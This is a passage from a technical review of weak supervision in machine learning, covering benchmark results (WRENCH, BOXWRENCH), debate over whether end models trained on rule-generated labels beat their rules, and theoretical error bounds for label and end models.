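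The small vision model was also pretrained, so some of its advantage may come from pretraining rather than the weak labels. Training it on a few hundred expert labels would have helped settle this. Tousi and colleagues did train it on labels from the older database and got an accuracy of 0.61, but those labels matched the experts' on only about 70% of the locations, so this is a weak test.

Tousi and DeSouza (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation*, found no such gain on a very different problem. They used the noisy output of a quantum computer to estimate what an error-free machine would have produced. Sixteen rules vote on whether the measured value of each qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, is likely to be wrong. The rules use evidence such as the number of operations on the qubit and its latest calibration data. Only eight were informative, since the others abstained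 or voted the same way on every example. The label model turns the votes into error rates, and a fixed formula uses these to correct the output.

Tousi and DeSouza used about 55,000 test circuits from two IBM machines to measure how much of the gap between the noisy and ideal outputs each method closed. The label model closed 24.3% of the gap on one machine and 28.8% on the other. Their best end model, a linear regression on circuit and hardware properties, closed 24.2% and 28.7%. They conclude that the end model's inputs added no useful information to what the rules already supplied. The gully detector, by contrast, learned from whole photographs, while its labelers had reduced each location to a few yes-or-no answers.

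Two other end models did much worse. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, closed 15.2% and 18.4% of the gap, and a logistic regression closed 8.3% and 11.7%. Tousi and DeSouza rounded the weak labels to "error" or "no error" before training these two models, and the correction formula needs an accurate error rate.

Tousi and DeSouza created their training labels without ideal outputs, but used a small set of ideal outputs to rescale the label model's probabilities. Computing an ideal output requires simulating the circuit on an ordinary computer, which quickly becomes impractical as circuits grow. It was still practical for their circuits, which all had five qubits.

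## Benchmarks that test whether weak supervision adds value

Most of the results in the previous section come from people testing their own systems on their own tasks. Benchmarks fix the datasets and labeling rules in advance, so researchers can compare methods on equal terms. They also help researchers test whether the end model beats its rules and whether the whole pipeline is worth using. These questions are easy to confuse, but an end model can beat its rules by a wide margin even when people would have done better to spend the same effort labeling examples by hand, or to ask a language model for the answers.

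### WRENCH

The WRENCH benchmark by Zhang and colleagues has 14 classification datasets, ranging from spam and film reviews to video frames and census records, and 8 tagging datasets, in which a model marks names or other terms in a text. Each dataset comes with 3 to 164 rules. Zhang and colleagues scored each label model directly on the test data. They then scored end models trained on that label model's output and the same kinds of end models trained on clean labels.

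The table shows scores on the ten text classification datasets for one label model, MeTaL, from the developers of Snorkel. The end model is BERT, a pretrained language model. Scores are accuracies, except for SMS, Spouse and CDR, where they are F1.

| Dataset | Label model alone | BERT, weak labels | BERT, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 71.0 | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 68.3 | 88.3 | 95.5 |
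| YouTube (spam) | 84.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| SMS (spam) | 7.1 | 90.4 | 97.0 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 62.3 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| TREC (question types) | 57.6 | 62.4 | 96.2 |
| Spouse (married couples) | 46.6 | 17.2 | – |
| CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 69.6 | 56.7 | 65.4 |
| SemEval (relations) | 71.0 | 70.8 | 95.4 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 52.0 | 56.2 | 89.8 |

BERT beats the label model on seven of the ten datasets, often by a lot. The gain on SMS is too large to come mostly from BERT correcting wrong labels, since BERT could hardly have learned to detect spam if the label model's output had been that bad. The label model's low score on SMS probably reflects how it treats messages that no rule covers.

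On CDR, the label model beats even the BERT model trained on clean labels. Ratner and colleagues found the opposite on their version of this task, but only after deleting half the database that some of the rules use. The label model scores much higher in WRENCH, which suggests that the rules there can look up many of the answers that BERT has to work out from the sentence. Spouse was also the only text task on which Ratner and colleagues' end model did worse than its label model.

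The tagging results are more mixed. BERT trained on majority votes has a higher F1 than the votes themselves on four datasets, by 4 to 11 points, and a lower one on the other four, by 0.5 to 6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to poor rules, whose errors the end model overfits. That may be true of the restaurant dataset, where the votes find only 36% of the terms, but it doesn't explain the loss on BC5CDR, a biomedical dataset. Majority vote has an F1 of 83.5 there, its highest on any tagging task, and BERT trained on the votes scores more than 5 points lower. BC5CDR has only 500 training texts, and BERT trained on clean labels for those texts still scores slightly below the votes, at 82.5. An end model may add little when the rules are this good and the training set is this small.

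WRENCH also shows that majority vote is hard to beat when followed by an end model. The next table gives average scores for end models trained on each label model's probabilities. FlyingSquid is the label model from *Fast and Three-rious*. The first three rows average over all 14 classification datasets and the last two over the ten text datasets, so scores are comparable within a row but not always between rows.

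| End model | Majority vote | MeTaL | Data programming | FlyingSquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 58.4 | 55.5 | 45.0 |
| Logistic regression | 69.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 59.3 |
| Small neural network | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 57.7 |
| BERT | 72.8 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 51.1 |
| RoBERTa | 73.6 | 71.1 | 67.1 | 47.9 |

MeTaL is ahead when there is no end model, but majority vote has the best average with every end model. A single dataset can skew these averages. With BERT, data programming trails majority vote by 5.6 points overall but is slightly ahead, 71.1 to 70.3, when SMS is left out, because it scores only 32.0 on SMS against majority vote's 94.9. Majority vote is part of the best combination on only one of the 14 datasets, but it rarely fails badly, which matters a lot to someone who can't tell in advance which label model suits their data. The end-model results of Wu and colleagues were similarly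 mixed.

WRENCH's results therefore mostly support the claim that end models beat their rules, at least in classification. They are weaker evidence that the pipeline is worth using. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the end model never sees a clean training label, but they chose the settings that scored best on a clean validation set and used the same set to decide when to stop training. For AGNews, that set has 12,000 labels.

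### The case against weak supervision

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) based their challenge in *Weaker Than You Think* on this use of clean labels. On eight WRENCH datasets, they trained five kinds of end model, all starting from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. The simplest just trains on the weak labels. COSINE, the most successful on WRENCH, adds self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions.

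They start by observing that weak supervision methods routinely use clean validation labels. WRENCH itself does so, and *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022), an earlier paper with Zhu as first author, calls it standard practice.

Next, Zhu and colleagues argue that the methods depend on those labels. They compared three ways of choosing the settings: a clean validation set, a validation set labeled by the rules, and no validation set at all, in which case they picked settings at random. They measured the relative gain over the weak labels,

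$$G = \frac{P_{\text{end model}} - P_{\text{weak labels}}}{P_{\text{weak labels}}} ,$$

where $P$ is accuracy or F1 on the test set. With clean validation labels, every method had a clear average gain. With weak validation labels, the gain almost disappeared, and the chosen settings did no better than random ones.

A further experiment suggests why. Early in training, RoBERTa's predictions agree with the clean labels better than with the weak ones, even though it trains only on the weak ones. Later it begins to reproduce the rules' mistakes. Training therefore has to stop in time, but a validation set labeled by the rules can't show when, because copying the rules raises the model's score. The early advantage comes from pretraining. Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million or 10 million words, instead of 100 billion, fit the weak labels faster than the clean ones and had difficulty exceeding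 the weak labels' accuracy at any stage.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that existing approaches don't work without clean validation data. Lang and colleagues provide a counterexample. They used weak labels to decide when to stop training and still gained about 5 points on covered film reviews. Their end model was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained network, which probably made it less able to memorize the rules' errors than a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa.

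There is also a question about the baseline. Zhu and colleagues list an accuracy of 81.2% for majority vote on AGNews, whereas Zhang and colleagues report between 61% and 64% for several label models on the same dataset. The difference is probably due to abstentions. The rules cover 69% of the articles, and there are four topics, so 81.2% accuracy on covered articles and random guessing on the rest would give

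$$0.691 \times 0.812 + 0.309 \times 0.25 = 0.638 .$$

The same calculation turns Zhu and colleagues' 73.9% for IMDb into 70.9%, again close to the WRENCH scores. Their listed accuracies therefore seem to leave out uncovered examples. If they measured gains against these accuracies, an end model with no gain on AGNews would still be about 17 points better than the rules combined with random guesses on uncovered examples. Without clean validation labels, end models would then still have gained from coverage expansion, though not from label correction.

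These figures also allow a rough test for label correction in WRENCH. BERT trained on majority votes reaches 86.3% accuracy on AGNews. If it had only matched the votes' accuracy on covered articles, it would have needed 97.5% on the uncovered ones to reach that score, but BERT trained on 96,000 clean labels gets just 90.8% overall. BERT must therefore have corrected some of the votes, unless the uncovered articles are unusually easy. It also had a clean validation set, so this result doesn't resolve Zhu and colleagues' objection.

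In the third step, Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa directly on the validation labels, with fixed settings and a fixed number of training steps so that this model needed no validation data of its own. With fewer than 5 clean labels per class, COSINE did better. With 10 per class, LoRA, a direct method that trains only a small number of added parameters, beat COSINE on three of the four datasets for classifying whole texts. On the fourth, AGNews, a different direct method beat COSINE. Classifying relations between two things in a text often took 10 to 20 labels per class. For finding names, 50 labeled sentences were enough on one dataset and 400 on the other, where 400 is only 0.3% of the weakly labeled sentences that COSINE used.

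*Stronger Than You Think* (2025), a reply to Zhu and colleagues, summarizes their finding as a need for only 50 labels. That is about right for the four text classification datasets, where 10 labels per class total 20 to 60. But Zhu and colleagues count labels per class, and ChemProt has ten classes, so 10 to 20 per class means 100 to 200 labels.

Zhu and colleagues also trained an end model on the weak labels and then continued training it on the clean ones. With 5 clean labels per class, the second stage usually helped. The simplest end model then matched or beat the more elaborate ones on nearly every task, so most of their apparent advantage disappeared. With 50 clean labels per class, or 500 labeled sentences for finding names, starting from weak labels improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets compared with training on the clean labels alone.

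In the second stage, clean labels help most when they contradict the rules. Performance fell sharply when more than 70% of the clean labels agreed with the weak ones, and was best at around 50% agreement. Clean labels that agree with the rules may just reinforce the bias the model has already learned, so a project with a small labeling budget might benefit from looking for examples that the rules are likely to get wrong.

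Zhu and colleagues add that rules take effort to write, because the writer must know the subject and be able to program. SemEval, for example, has 164 rules for 1,749 training examples, and the average rule labels about 13 of them. If writing a rule takes as long as labeling ten examples, a person could label almost the entire training set in the time it takes to write the rules.

With clean validation data, all five methods that Zhu and colleagues tested beat the weak labels, and even a handful of validation labels was usually enough. End models can still beat their rules, then, but the results undermine the claim that the pipeline is worth using on these datasets. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that all of their tasks are in English, for which strong pretrained models exist, and that training on a few clean labels may work less well in languages without such models. They also note that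 many of the WRENCH rules are simple keyword searches or text patterns.

### Harder tasks and better rules

A benchmark with poor rules can make weak supervision look useless. On ChemProt, the average WRENCH rule is right only 47% of the time when it votes. The best weakly supervised model there reaches 61.6% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for BERT trained on clean labels. Training on a small number of clean labels is enough to match a weakly supervised model with such low accuracy.

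BOXWRENCH, the benchmark in *Stronger Than You Think*, is meant to be closer to practical use. It includes ChemProt with rewritten rules and several tasks with many categories. Banking77 has 77 categories of bank customers' questions, and Amazon31 has 31 categories of product reviews. Claude9 (unrelated to the language model) has nine categories of clauses in terms of service, based on whether and how they are unfair to consumers.

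For each task, the benchmark compares three models as the number of clean labels grows:

- One trains only on the clean labels.
- One trains on weak labels and uses the clean ones for validation.
- One trains on weak labels first and then continues on the clean ones.

Weak supervision counts as useful if either of the last two is significantly better than the first. The crossover point is therefore the number of clean labels at which weak labels stop helping, even when the model also trains on every available clean label. This test is more generous to weak supervision than measuring how many clean labels the rules can replace, and it suits someone who already has the clean labels and is deciding whether to write rules as well.

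The paper first repeats the earlier experiment and gets a similar result, with a crossover point below 200 labels on four of six datasets. The new tasks need far more labels to reach that point. Banking77 and Amazon31 need more than 1,000, and the paper finds no crossover point for Claude9.

Banking77 has only 1,000 validation labels, and the clean-label model never catches up within them, so the crossover point could be just above 1,000 labels or far higher. On Amazon31, weak supervision leads by less than one point from about 1,450 labels onward. The Amazon31 data has since been withdrawn, which makes the result hard for others to check.

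For Claude9, the paper reports that a gap of about 5% remains, but its tables show a difference of 23.5 points in macro-F1 and only 0.1 points in accuracy. The two metrics can differ this much when some categories are rare, because macro-F1 gives every category equal weight while accuracy depends mostly on the common ones. Whether weak supervision is worthwhile on Claude9 therefore depends on how much the rare categories matter, as they would to a lawyer looking for unusual unfair clauses.

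Rewriting the ChemProt rules is useful because it changes the quality of the rules but not the task. However, the paper reports two different accuracies for the ChemProt model trained on clean labels, 61.3% in one table and 81.6% in another, so it is unclear how close weak supervision with the new rules comes to matching that model.

The two benchmarks' results are more consistent than their titles suggest, because the clean labels seem to catch up at a similar rate in both when counted per category. On Banking77, 1,000 labels are only about 13 per category. Zhu and colleagues found that weak labels could still add something at such small numbers if the model also trained on the clean ones. On Amazon31, 1,450 labels are about 47 per category, and the remaining lead of less than one point is close to what Zhu and colleagues found at 50 per class. A project with two categories can probably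 collect 50 labels for each by hand in an afternoon. One with 77 categories would need nearly 4,000 labels, and more if some categories are rare and people have to search for examples.

Writing rules also takes more work when there are more categories, since each category needs at least one rule that votes for it. Neither benchmark measures the hours people spent writing rules and labeling examples, which someone choosing between rules and hand labeling would most want to know.

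### Prompting a language model instead

A project can also skip both the rules and the training and ask a large language model to classify each example. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Zhao and colleagues, who reached 85.9% on AGNews with hand-designed prompts and four labeled examples. COSINE needed 20 labeled validation examples to reach 84.2%, and even with all 12,000 validation labels, the best weakly supervised model in WRENCH reaches only 88.2%. Language models have improved a great deal since 2021, so this baseline is probably much harder to beat now. But AGNews is an easy case for prompting because news topics are common knowledge. A task that depends on a company's own categories would require longer instructions or more examples.

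*AutoWS-Bench-101* includes this alternative for rules that a program generates from 100 clean labels. It compares using these rules with training a model on the labels and with taking predictions from a large pretrained model that has seen no examples of the task. In many settings, the automated rules had to draw on a large pretrained model to beat simple methods that use only a few labels. In those cases, much of the useful information may come from the pretrained model, so its own predictions are the natural baseline.

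The labelers for the 2025 gully detector of Tousi, Farag and colleagues were prompted vision-language models. The end model outperformed the best of them by 5 points, and therefore outperformed direct prompting of those models, but a stronger prompted model might have matched it.

Prompting can also be expensive at scale. Huang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 costs about 16 cents per document. At that price, labeling the 6.5 million examples in Google's product task would cost about $1 million, although prices vary greatly between models. A small end model is much cheaper to run, and it can be trained on labels from a prompted model that is too slow or expensive to use on every input. The prompted model is then a labeling function, so comparing the end model with its labeling functions means comparing it with direct prompting.

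## Error assumptions behind the first guarantees

The early guarantees for data programming give conditions under which weak labels are good enough to train on, but they can't explain why end models outperform their training labels. Ratner and colleagues proved the first guarantee in 2016, and several later proofs reuse its assumptions. One of these assumptions implies that no end model can be more accurate than an ideal label model. A mathematical guarantee with realistic assumptions might explain why end models beat their labeling functions, whereas benchmarks can only show how often they do.

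### Theorem 1 of data programming

The theorem covers a task with two equally common categories. Every rule labels 30% to 50% of the examples, and 80% to 90% of its labels are correct. The end model is a logistic regression, which computes a probability from a weighted sum of features. The features, written $f(x)$, are numbers that describe an example, such as word counts.

Ratner and colleagues assume three conditions:

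1. The label model has the right form. With some setting of the rules' coverages and accuracies, it matches the true joint distribution of votes and labels. Their label model treats the rules as independent given the true label, so the real rules must be independent in this sense too.
2. Given the votes, the features provide no further information about the true label.
3. Training brings the end model's noise-aware loss to within $\chi$ of the lowest possible value, on average.

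Suppose there are $m \geq 2000$ rules, and the number of unlabeled training examples satisfies

$$|S| \geq \frac{356}{\epsilon^2} \log\left(\frac{m}{3\epsilon}\right),$$

where $S$ is the whole training set, not only its covered part. The label model's estimates of the rules' accuracies then have an average squared error of at most $\epsilon^2$. The end model's expected loss is at most $\chi + \epsilon/(27\rho)$ above the lowest loss of any logistic regression on the same features, where $\rho$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights.

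With 2,000 rules and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula requires $35{,}600 \times 8.80$, or about 313,000 unlabeled examples. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it requires almost 40 million. The strength of the resulting guarantee depends on $\rho$. If $\rho = 0.01$, then $\epsilon = 0.1$ guarantees a loss within 0.37 of the best, plus $\chi$. A model that always predicts a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, so the guarantee is loose but still informative. If $\rho = 0.001$, the margin is 3.7, and even that model falls within it.

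According to Ratner and colleagues, data programming learns at the same rate as methods that use labeled data. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best loss, ordinary supervised learning typically needs a number of clean labels proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. With a fixed number of rules, data programming needs a number of unlabeled examples that grows in the same way. In both cases, halving the excess loss takes roughly four times as many examples.

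The rate leaves out constant factors, so a weak label may be less useful than a clean one even when the two share a rate. The theorem also compares the end model with the best logistic regression, which may do worse than the label model. On the Spouses task, even a network trained on hand labels did worse than the label model.

The theorem's requirements are also far from practice. Ratner and colleagues say they chose 2,000 rules to simplify the statement, but their proof still needs about 1,900 with these coverages and accuracies, and their own tasks used between 7 and 146. They call the assumed ranges arbitrary but roughly consistent with their experience. However, seven independent rules that each covered 30% of the examples would together cover 92%, while the seven rules in their pharmacogenomics task covered 7.7%.

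The proof needs so many rules because the votes have to make the true label almost certain. Otherwise, the search for the rules' accuracies could converge to wrong values. With 2,000 rules, this requirement implies that an ideal label model is wrong on fewer than one example in 100,000. Each example receives at least 600 votes on average, compared with 1.2 to 2.3 in the Snorkel applications. An end model therefore has almost no wrong labels to correct and almost no uncovered examples to label.

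### Three kinds of independence

The word "independent" can refer to three different assumptions about rules, labels and features.

| Assumption | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | $\lambda_i \perp \lambda_j \mid y$ | Among examples with the same true label, one rule's vote doesn't help predict another's |
| Sufficient votes | $y \perp f(x) \mid \lambda(x)$ | Among examples with the same votes, the features don't help predict the true label |
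| Random errors | $\lambda(x) \perp f(x) \mid y$ | Among examples with the same true label, the features don't help predict the votes |

Label models assume that rules are independent so that they can estimate accuracies from agreement rates. The assumption doesn't involve the features, so it doesn't directly affect what an end model can learn from them. Ratner and colleagues relax it in a second theorem, which lets rule writers specify in the label model that two rules are near duplicates or that one corrects another's mistakes. That theorem still assumes there are enough votes.

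Sufficient votes and random errors look similar in the table, but they have opposite consequences for the end model.

### If the votes are sufficient

In the earlier example, three rules voted plus, minus and minus, and the label model gave plus a probability of 0.62. If the votes are sufficient, 62% of the examples with those votes are positive no matter what else they contain. A classifier that had both the votes and the features could do no better than answer plus for all of them. In general,

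$$P(y \mid f(x), \lambda(x)) = P(y \mid \lambda(x)),$$

and an ideal label model already knows the right-hand side. An end model, which has only the features, can't be more accurate. It could still beat a label model that has estimated the rules' accuracies badly, but it can't extract anything from the features that the votes lack.

The same equation applies when every rule abstains. All uncovered examples then have the same probability of being positive, so the features don't help distinguish them. "Subscribe to me and I'll subscribe back!!!" would be no more likely to be spam than "This looks so fun and it's a good song". The best a classifier could do is assign every uncovered example to whichever category is more common among them.

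Lang and colleagues' film review experiment contradicts this assumption. Their end model correctly classified most of the uncovered reviews in both classes, whereas giving every review the same label would get one class entirely wrong. Lang and colleagues also object to the assumption in principle, because it would mean that training a classifier does not improve accuracy.

Assuming that the votes are sufficient makes the proof much simpler. The noise-aware loss averages over the label model's probabilities, which depend only on the votes, while the loss that matters depends on the true labels. If the votes are sufficient and the label model is ideal, the two losses are equal on average, which leaves only estimation error and imperfect training to account for in the proof. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (2018) makes the same assumption and describes its assumptions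 as "intended primarily to illustrate the connection" between the label model's accuracy and the end model's performance. They illustrate only that a better label model gives a better end model.

### If the errors are random

Suppose instead that each weak label is wrong with probability $\alpha$, whatever the example contains. (From here on, $\alpha$ is an error rate, not a rule's accuracy.) Let $\eta$ be the probability that the true label is plus, given the features. A weak label of plus is either a correct label on a positive example or a wrong label on a negative one, so

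$$P(\tilde{y} = + \mid f(x)) = (1-\alpha)\,\eta + \alpha\,(1-\eta) = \alpha + (1-2\alpha)\,\eta .$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0.9$, this probability is $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.66$. An end model that learns it still answers plus, just as it would after training on clean labels. The decision is unchanged for every other example too, as long as $\alpha$ is below one half, because

$$\alpha + (1-2\alpha)\,\eta - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\alpha)\left(\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

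and the two sides of one half stay where they were. With enough data, a suitable end model can therefore make the same decisions as the best model trained on clean labels. If the features determine the true label completely, it can reach 100% accuracy after training on labels that are only 70% accurate.

The errors do make learning slower. In the example, they bring the probability from 0.4 above one half to only 0.16 above it, and the number of labels needed to detect such a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. As a rule of thumb, training therefore takes

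$$\frac{1}{(1-2\alpha)^2}$$

times as many weak labels as clean ones. The factor is 2.8 when 20% of the labels are wrong, 6.25 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. By this estimate, 6,250 labels with 30% errors do the work of 1,000 clean ones. The true cost is higher when clean labels would be nearly unanimous, because clean labels then also vary less. At $\eta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.3$ the factor is about 16. Unlabeled examples are often plentiful enough to make either factor affordable.

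The decisions stay exactly the same only if both categories have the same error rate. The two-word rule in the film review experiment is wrong on 10.5% of the negative reviews it covers and 32.9% of the positive ones. If those errors were random, the end model would answer "positive" only when

$$0.105 + (1 - 0.105 - 0.329)\,\eta > 0.5 ,$$

which means that a covered review would need about a 70% chance of being positive. Abstentions matter in the same way. If rules abstain at random and equally often in both categories, covered and uncovered examples look alike, and what the end model learns from the first carries over to the second. If they abstain more often in one category, the end model learns from a distorted class balance.

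Random errors and sufficient votes can't both hold in any useful task. Suppose the example with $\eta = 0.9$ has a weak label of minus. The features give odds of 9 to 1 for plus, and a minus label that is wrong 30% of the time multiplies those odds by 3/7, so the probability of plus is 0.79. If the votes were sufficient, the features would make no difference, and with equally common categories the probability would be 0.3. The two probabilities agree for every example only if the features never help to predict the label or the weak labels are never wrong.

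The noise-aware loss is correct when the votes are sufficient for the label, but it behaves differently when the errors are random. With equally common categories, the label model assigns plus a probability of 0.7 after a plus vote and 0.3 after a minus vote. An example whose true probability of plus is 0.9 gets a plus vote with probability 0.66, so an end model trained on the label model's probabilities learns $0.66 \times 0.7 + 0.34 \times 0.3 = 0.564$ for it. The end model still chooses the right category, but with far too little confidence. It can therefore have a low error rate without a low logistic loss, and Theorem 1 is about the loss.

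### Why fixed rules generally satisfy neither assumption

A rule is a program, so it gives the same text the same label every time. The spam rule labels any comment containing "check out" as spam, so a thousand harmless comments with the phrase would all get the wrong label, with no correct labels among them to outweigh the errors. Lang and colleagues make the general point that a rule is always wrong on some examples and always right on others, with no outside noise process corrupting the labels.

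For the full text of a comment, the probability of a spam label is therefore either 0 or 1, never an intermediate value like 0.66. An end model that can detect the phrase can learn to copy the rule perfectly, and more data only brings it closer to doing so. The word-count classifier in the film review experiment copied its rule in this way when it matched the rule's accuracy on covered reviews. If the errors had been random, no classifier could have reproduced the weak labels so closely, because nothing in the text would have indicated which labels were wrong.

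The assumption of sufficient votes fails for a different reason. A person can usually tell from a comment's text whether it is spam, so the text determines the true label. The votes would then be sufficient only if items with the same votes always had the same true label. The six comments in the first example violate this condition, since one of the two comments with no votes is spam and the other isn't. The "incredible burden" review violates it too, since it gets the same vote as many favorable reviews.

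Random errors are more plausible when a crowd worker occasionally clicks the wrong button, or when the end model can't see what triggered the rule. Ratner and colleagues seem to have created such a case in a synthetic experiment. They set each rule's coverage and accuracy and drew 1,000 features correlated with the true label. If they drew the votes and features separately, as the description suggests, the errors were random and the votes were not sufficient, so the experiment violated the theorem's second condition.

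### The FlyingSquid bound

Fu and colleagues removed the requirement that the label model match the real distribution exactly. For a loss between 0 and 1, their theorem bounds how much worse the end model is than the best model of its kind:

$$E[L(\hat{w}) - L(w^*)] \leq \gamma(n) + \frac{8k}{e_{\min}} \lVert \hat{\mu} - \mu \rVert + 2\sqrt{2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid x)\,\Vert\, P_\mu(y \mid x)\big)} .$$

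$\hat{w}$ is the trained end model's parameters, and $w^*$ is the best possible ones. $\gamma(n)$ is the error from training on only $n$ examples. The next term is the error in the label model's estimated parameters $\hat{\mu}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of categories $k$ and on how the votes and labels vary together. Both terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which Fu and colleagues again describe as the same rate as supervised learning.

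The last term doesn't shrink with more data. It compares an example's true label probabilities with the label model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the text makes the label certain but the votes leave doubt, these probabilities differ and the bound gets worse. The end model could use the text to resolve that doubt, but the bound doesn't account for this.

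Lang and colleagues worked out how large this penalty is in a simple case. There are two equally common categories and a single rule, whose error rate $\alpha$ and coverage $c$ are the same in both. The label model is ideal, and the text determines the true label. They use a tighter version of the inequality from an intermediate step of the proof, which adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

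| Examples | Share of all examples | Label model's probability for the true label | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, weak label right | $c(1-\alpha)$ | $1-\alpha$ | $2\alpha$ |
| Covered, weak label wrong | $c\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $2(1-\alpha)$ |
| Uncovered | $1-c$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ | 1 |

Weighting each sum by its share gives the bound

$$\text{error} \leq c \cdot 4\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-c) .$$

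With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a coverage of 0.4, the bound on the end model's error rate is $0.4 \times 0.64 + 0.6 = 0.856$. The weak labels, with coin tosses for uncovered examples, have an error rate of $0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.38$. On covered examples alone, the bound is 64%, although only 20% of the training labels are wrong. The bound also counts every uncovered example as an error, so even with a perfect rule, it is no better than tossing a coin for every example unless coverage exceeds one half.

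This simplified formula gives a smaller bound than the original result because Lang and colleagues left out a term that is never negative. The term is the rate at which the end model disagrees with labels drawn from the label model's probabilities, and in this example it is at least 0.38. Including it raises the bound to at least 1.236, but no error rate can exceed 1. In the divergence form that Fu and colleagues state, the last term alone is about 2.2. The inequality is still true, but in a case like this it gives no information about how accurate the end model will be.

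The omitted term does depend on the end model, but it gives the worse classifier a smaller error bound, because a classifier that copies the rule disagrees less with the weak labels than one that corrects them. A useful bound has to take the end model into account in some other way. In the film review experiment, the same weak labels produced both a good classifier and one with 50.1% accuracy, so any bound that covers both without distinguishing between them has to allow an error rate of at least 49.9%.

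Fu and colleagues' experiments also show end models gaining from information that the votes lack. Across seven text and video tasks, the end model's average F1 was 0.8 to 11.3 points higher than the label model's on six and 1.1 points lower on the seventh. They treat three of the seven as near ties. To find commercials in television broadcasts, for example, the rules used simple cues such as black frames, and the end model scored 92.3 while the label model scored 88.4. Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to subtler visual features that the network could learn from the images. The end model scored lower than the label model on finding interviews with Bernie Sanders, where the rules used a face classifier already trained on thousands of pictures of him.

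### Later bounds

*Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021) relaxes another part of the theory by bounding the damage when the label model has the wrong dependencies between rules. It still assumes that the votes are sufficient, so its bound can't show that an end model can use the features to improve on an ideal label model.

*Generative Modeling Helps Weak Supervision (and Vice Versa)* (2022) proves a bound for the case where the rules label none of the real examples. The end model trains only on artificial examples that a generative model produces and the rules can label. The bound shows that the end model can still learn, but it includes a penalty for the rules' errors. It therefore limits the harm those errors do and doesn't show that the end model corrects them.

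Lang and colleagues assume that wrongly labeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors and that the end model usually gives neighbors the same label. Under these assumptions, their bound on the end model's error can be lower than the weak labels' error rate. For negative film reviews that the labeling rule covers, the bound is 5%, while the rule is wrong on about 11%.

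## How similar examples let a student correct and extend its labels

The 5% bound for negative film reviews comes from a theory about similar examples. The two-word rule labels the "incredible burden" review positive, but many reviewers express the same dislike with the word "horrible", and the rule labels their reviews negative. A student that treats similar reviews alike has to give them all the same label. Labeling them all positive would match the rule's mistake on the burden review but contradict its labels on the many "horrible" reviews, so the student fits the weak labels best by correctly labeling them all negative.

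The same reasoning applies to reviews that the rule leaves unlabeled. "Watching it was a burden" contains neither word, but it resembles negative reviews that the rule does label, so the student should label it negative too. Lang and colleagues turned both arguments into bounds on the student's error.

### Two students of one rule

Whether a student treats similar reviews alike depends on how it represents them. The word-count classifier could copy the rule by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. Those weights fit every weak label perfectly, so fitting the labels did not require learning about any other word.

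SentenceBERT gives "an incredible burden" and "a horrible burden" similar representations, so a linear classifier used as the student can't easily give them different labels. In the worst of five training runs, this student disagreed with the weak labels on 12% of the covered negative reviews and 29% of the positive ones. A student has to disagree with its labels to correct them, but it can also disagree with labels that were right.

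### Neighborhoods, robustness and expansion

The neighborhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$ of an example $x$ is the set of examples that count as similar to it. For texts, these could be paraphrases of $x$, or all texts whose representations lie within some distance of the representation of $x$. The theory works with any symmetric definition, meaning that if $x'$ is a neighbor of $x$, then $x$ is a neighbor of $x'$. The neighborhood $\mathcal{N}(U)$ of a set $U$ contains every neighbor of each of its members.

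A student $f$ is robust at $x$ if it gives every neighbor of $x$ the same label it gives $x$. $R(f)$ is the set of examples where it is robust, and $\overline{R(f)}$ is the set where it isn't.

Expansion means that large sets have large neighborhoods. For two sets of examples $A$ and $B$, the data satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion on $(A,B)$ if every subset $U$ of $B$ with $P(U \mid B) > q$ also has

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B).$$

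Here $c$ is an expansion factor, not the coverage. Let $A$ be the negative reviews that the rule mislabels and $B$ the negative reviews that it labels correctly. With $c = 0.85$, any 80% of the correctly labeled reviews have more than 68% of the mislabeled ones among their neighbors. The threshold $q$ exempts small sets, which may have few neighbors.

Lang and colleagues require this only of subsets that some possible student can produce, such as the reviews a particular student classifies correctly. Requiring it of every subset would be too strict, and checking them all would be computationally intractable.

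### The bound for covered examples

Let $S_i$ be the covered examples whose true label is $i$. The rule mislabels a share $\alpha_i$ of them, where $\alpha_i$ must satisfy $0 < \alpha_i < 1/2$. $S_i^{good}$ contains the correctly labeled examples and $S_i^{bad}$ the mislabeled ones. The student $f$ disagrees with the weak label $\tilde{y}$ on a share $\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde{y} \mid S_i)$ of $S_i$, and its error rate against the true label $y$ is $\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S_i)$.

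Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 has two conditions:

1. For each possible student, take the examples in $S_i^{good}$ where it is both right and robust. These sets satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion on $(S_i^{bad}, S_i^{good})$, with $q < \tfrac{3}{4}(1-2\alpha_i)$.
2. The trained student either disagrees with the weak label or isn't robust on at most $(1-\alpha_i+3c\alpha_i)/4$ of the examples in $S_i$.

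The true error rate then satisfies

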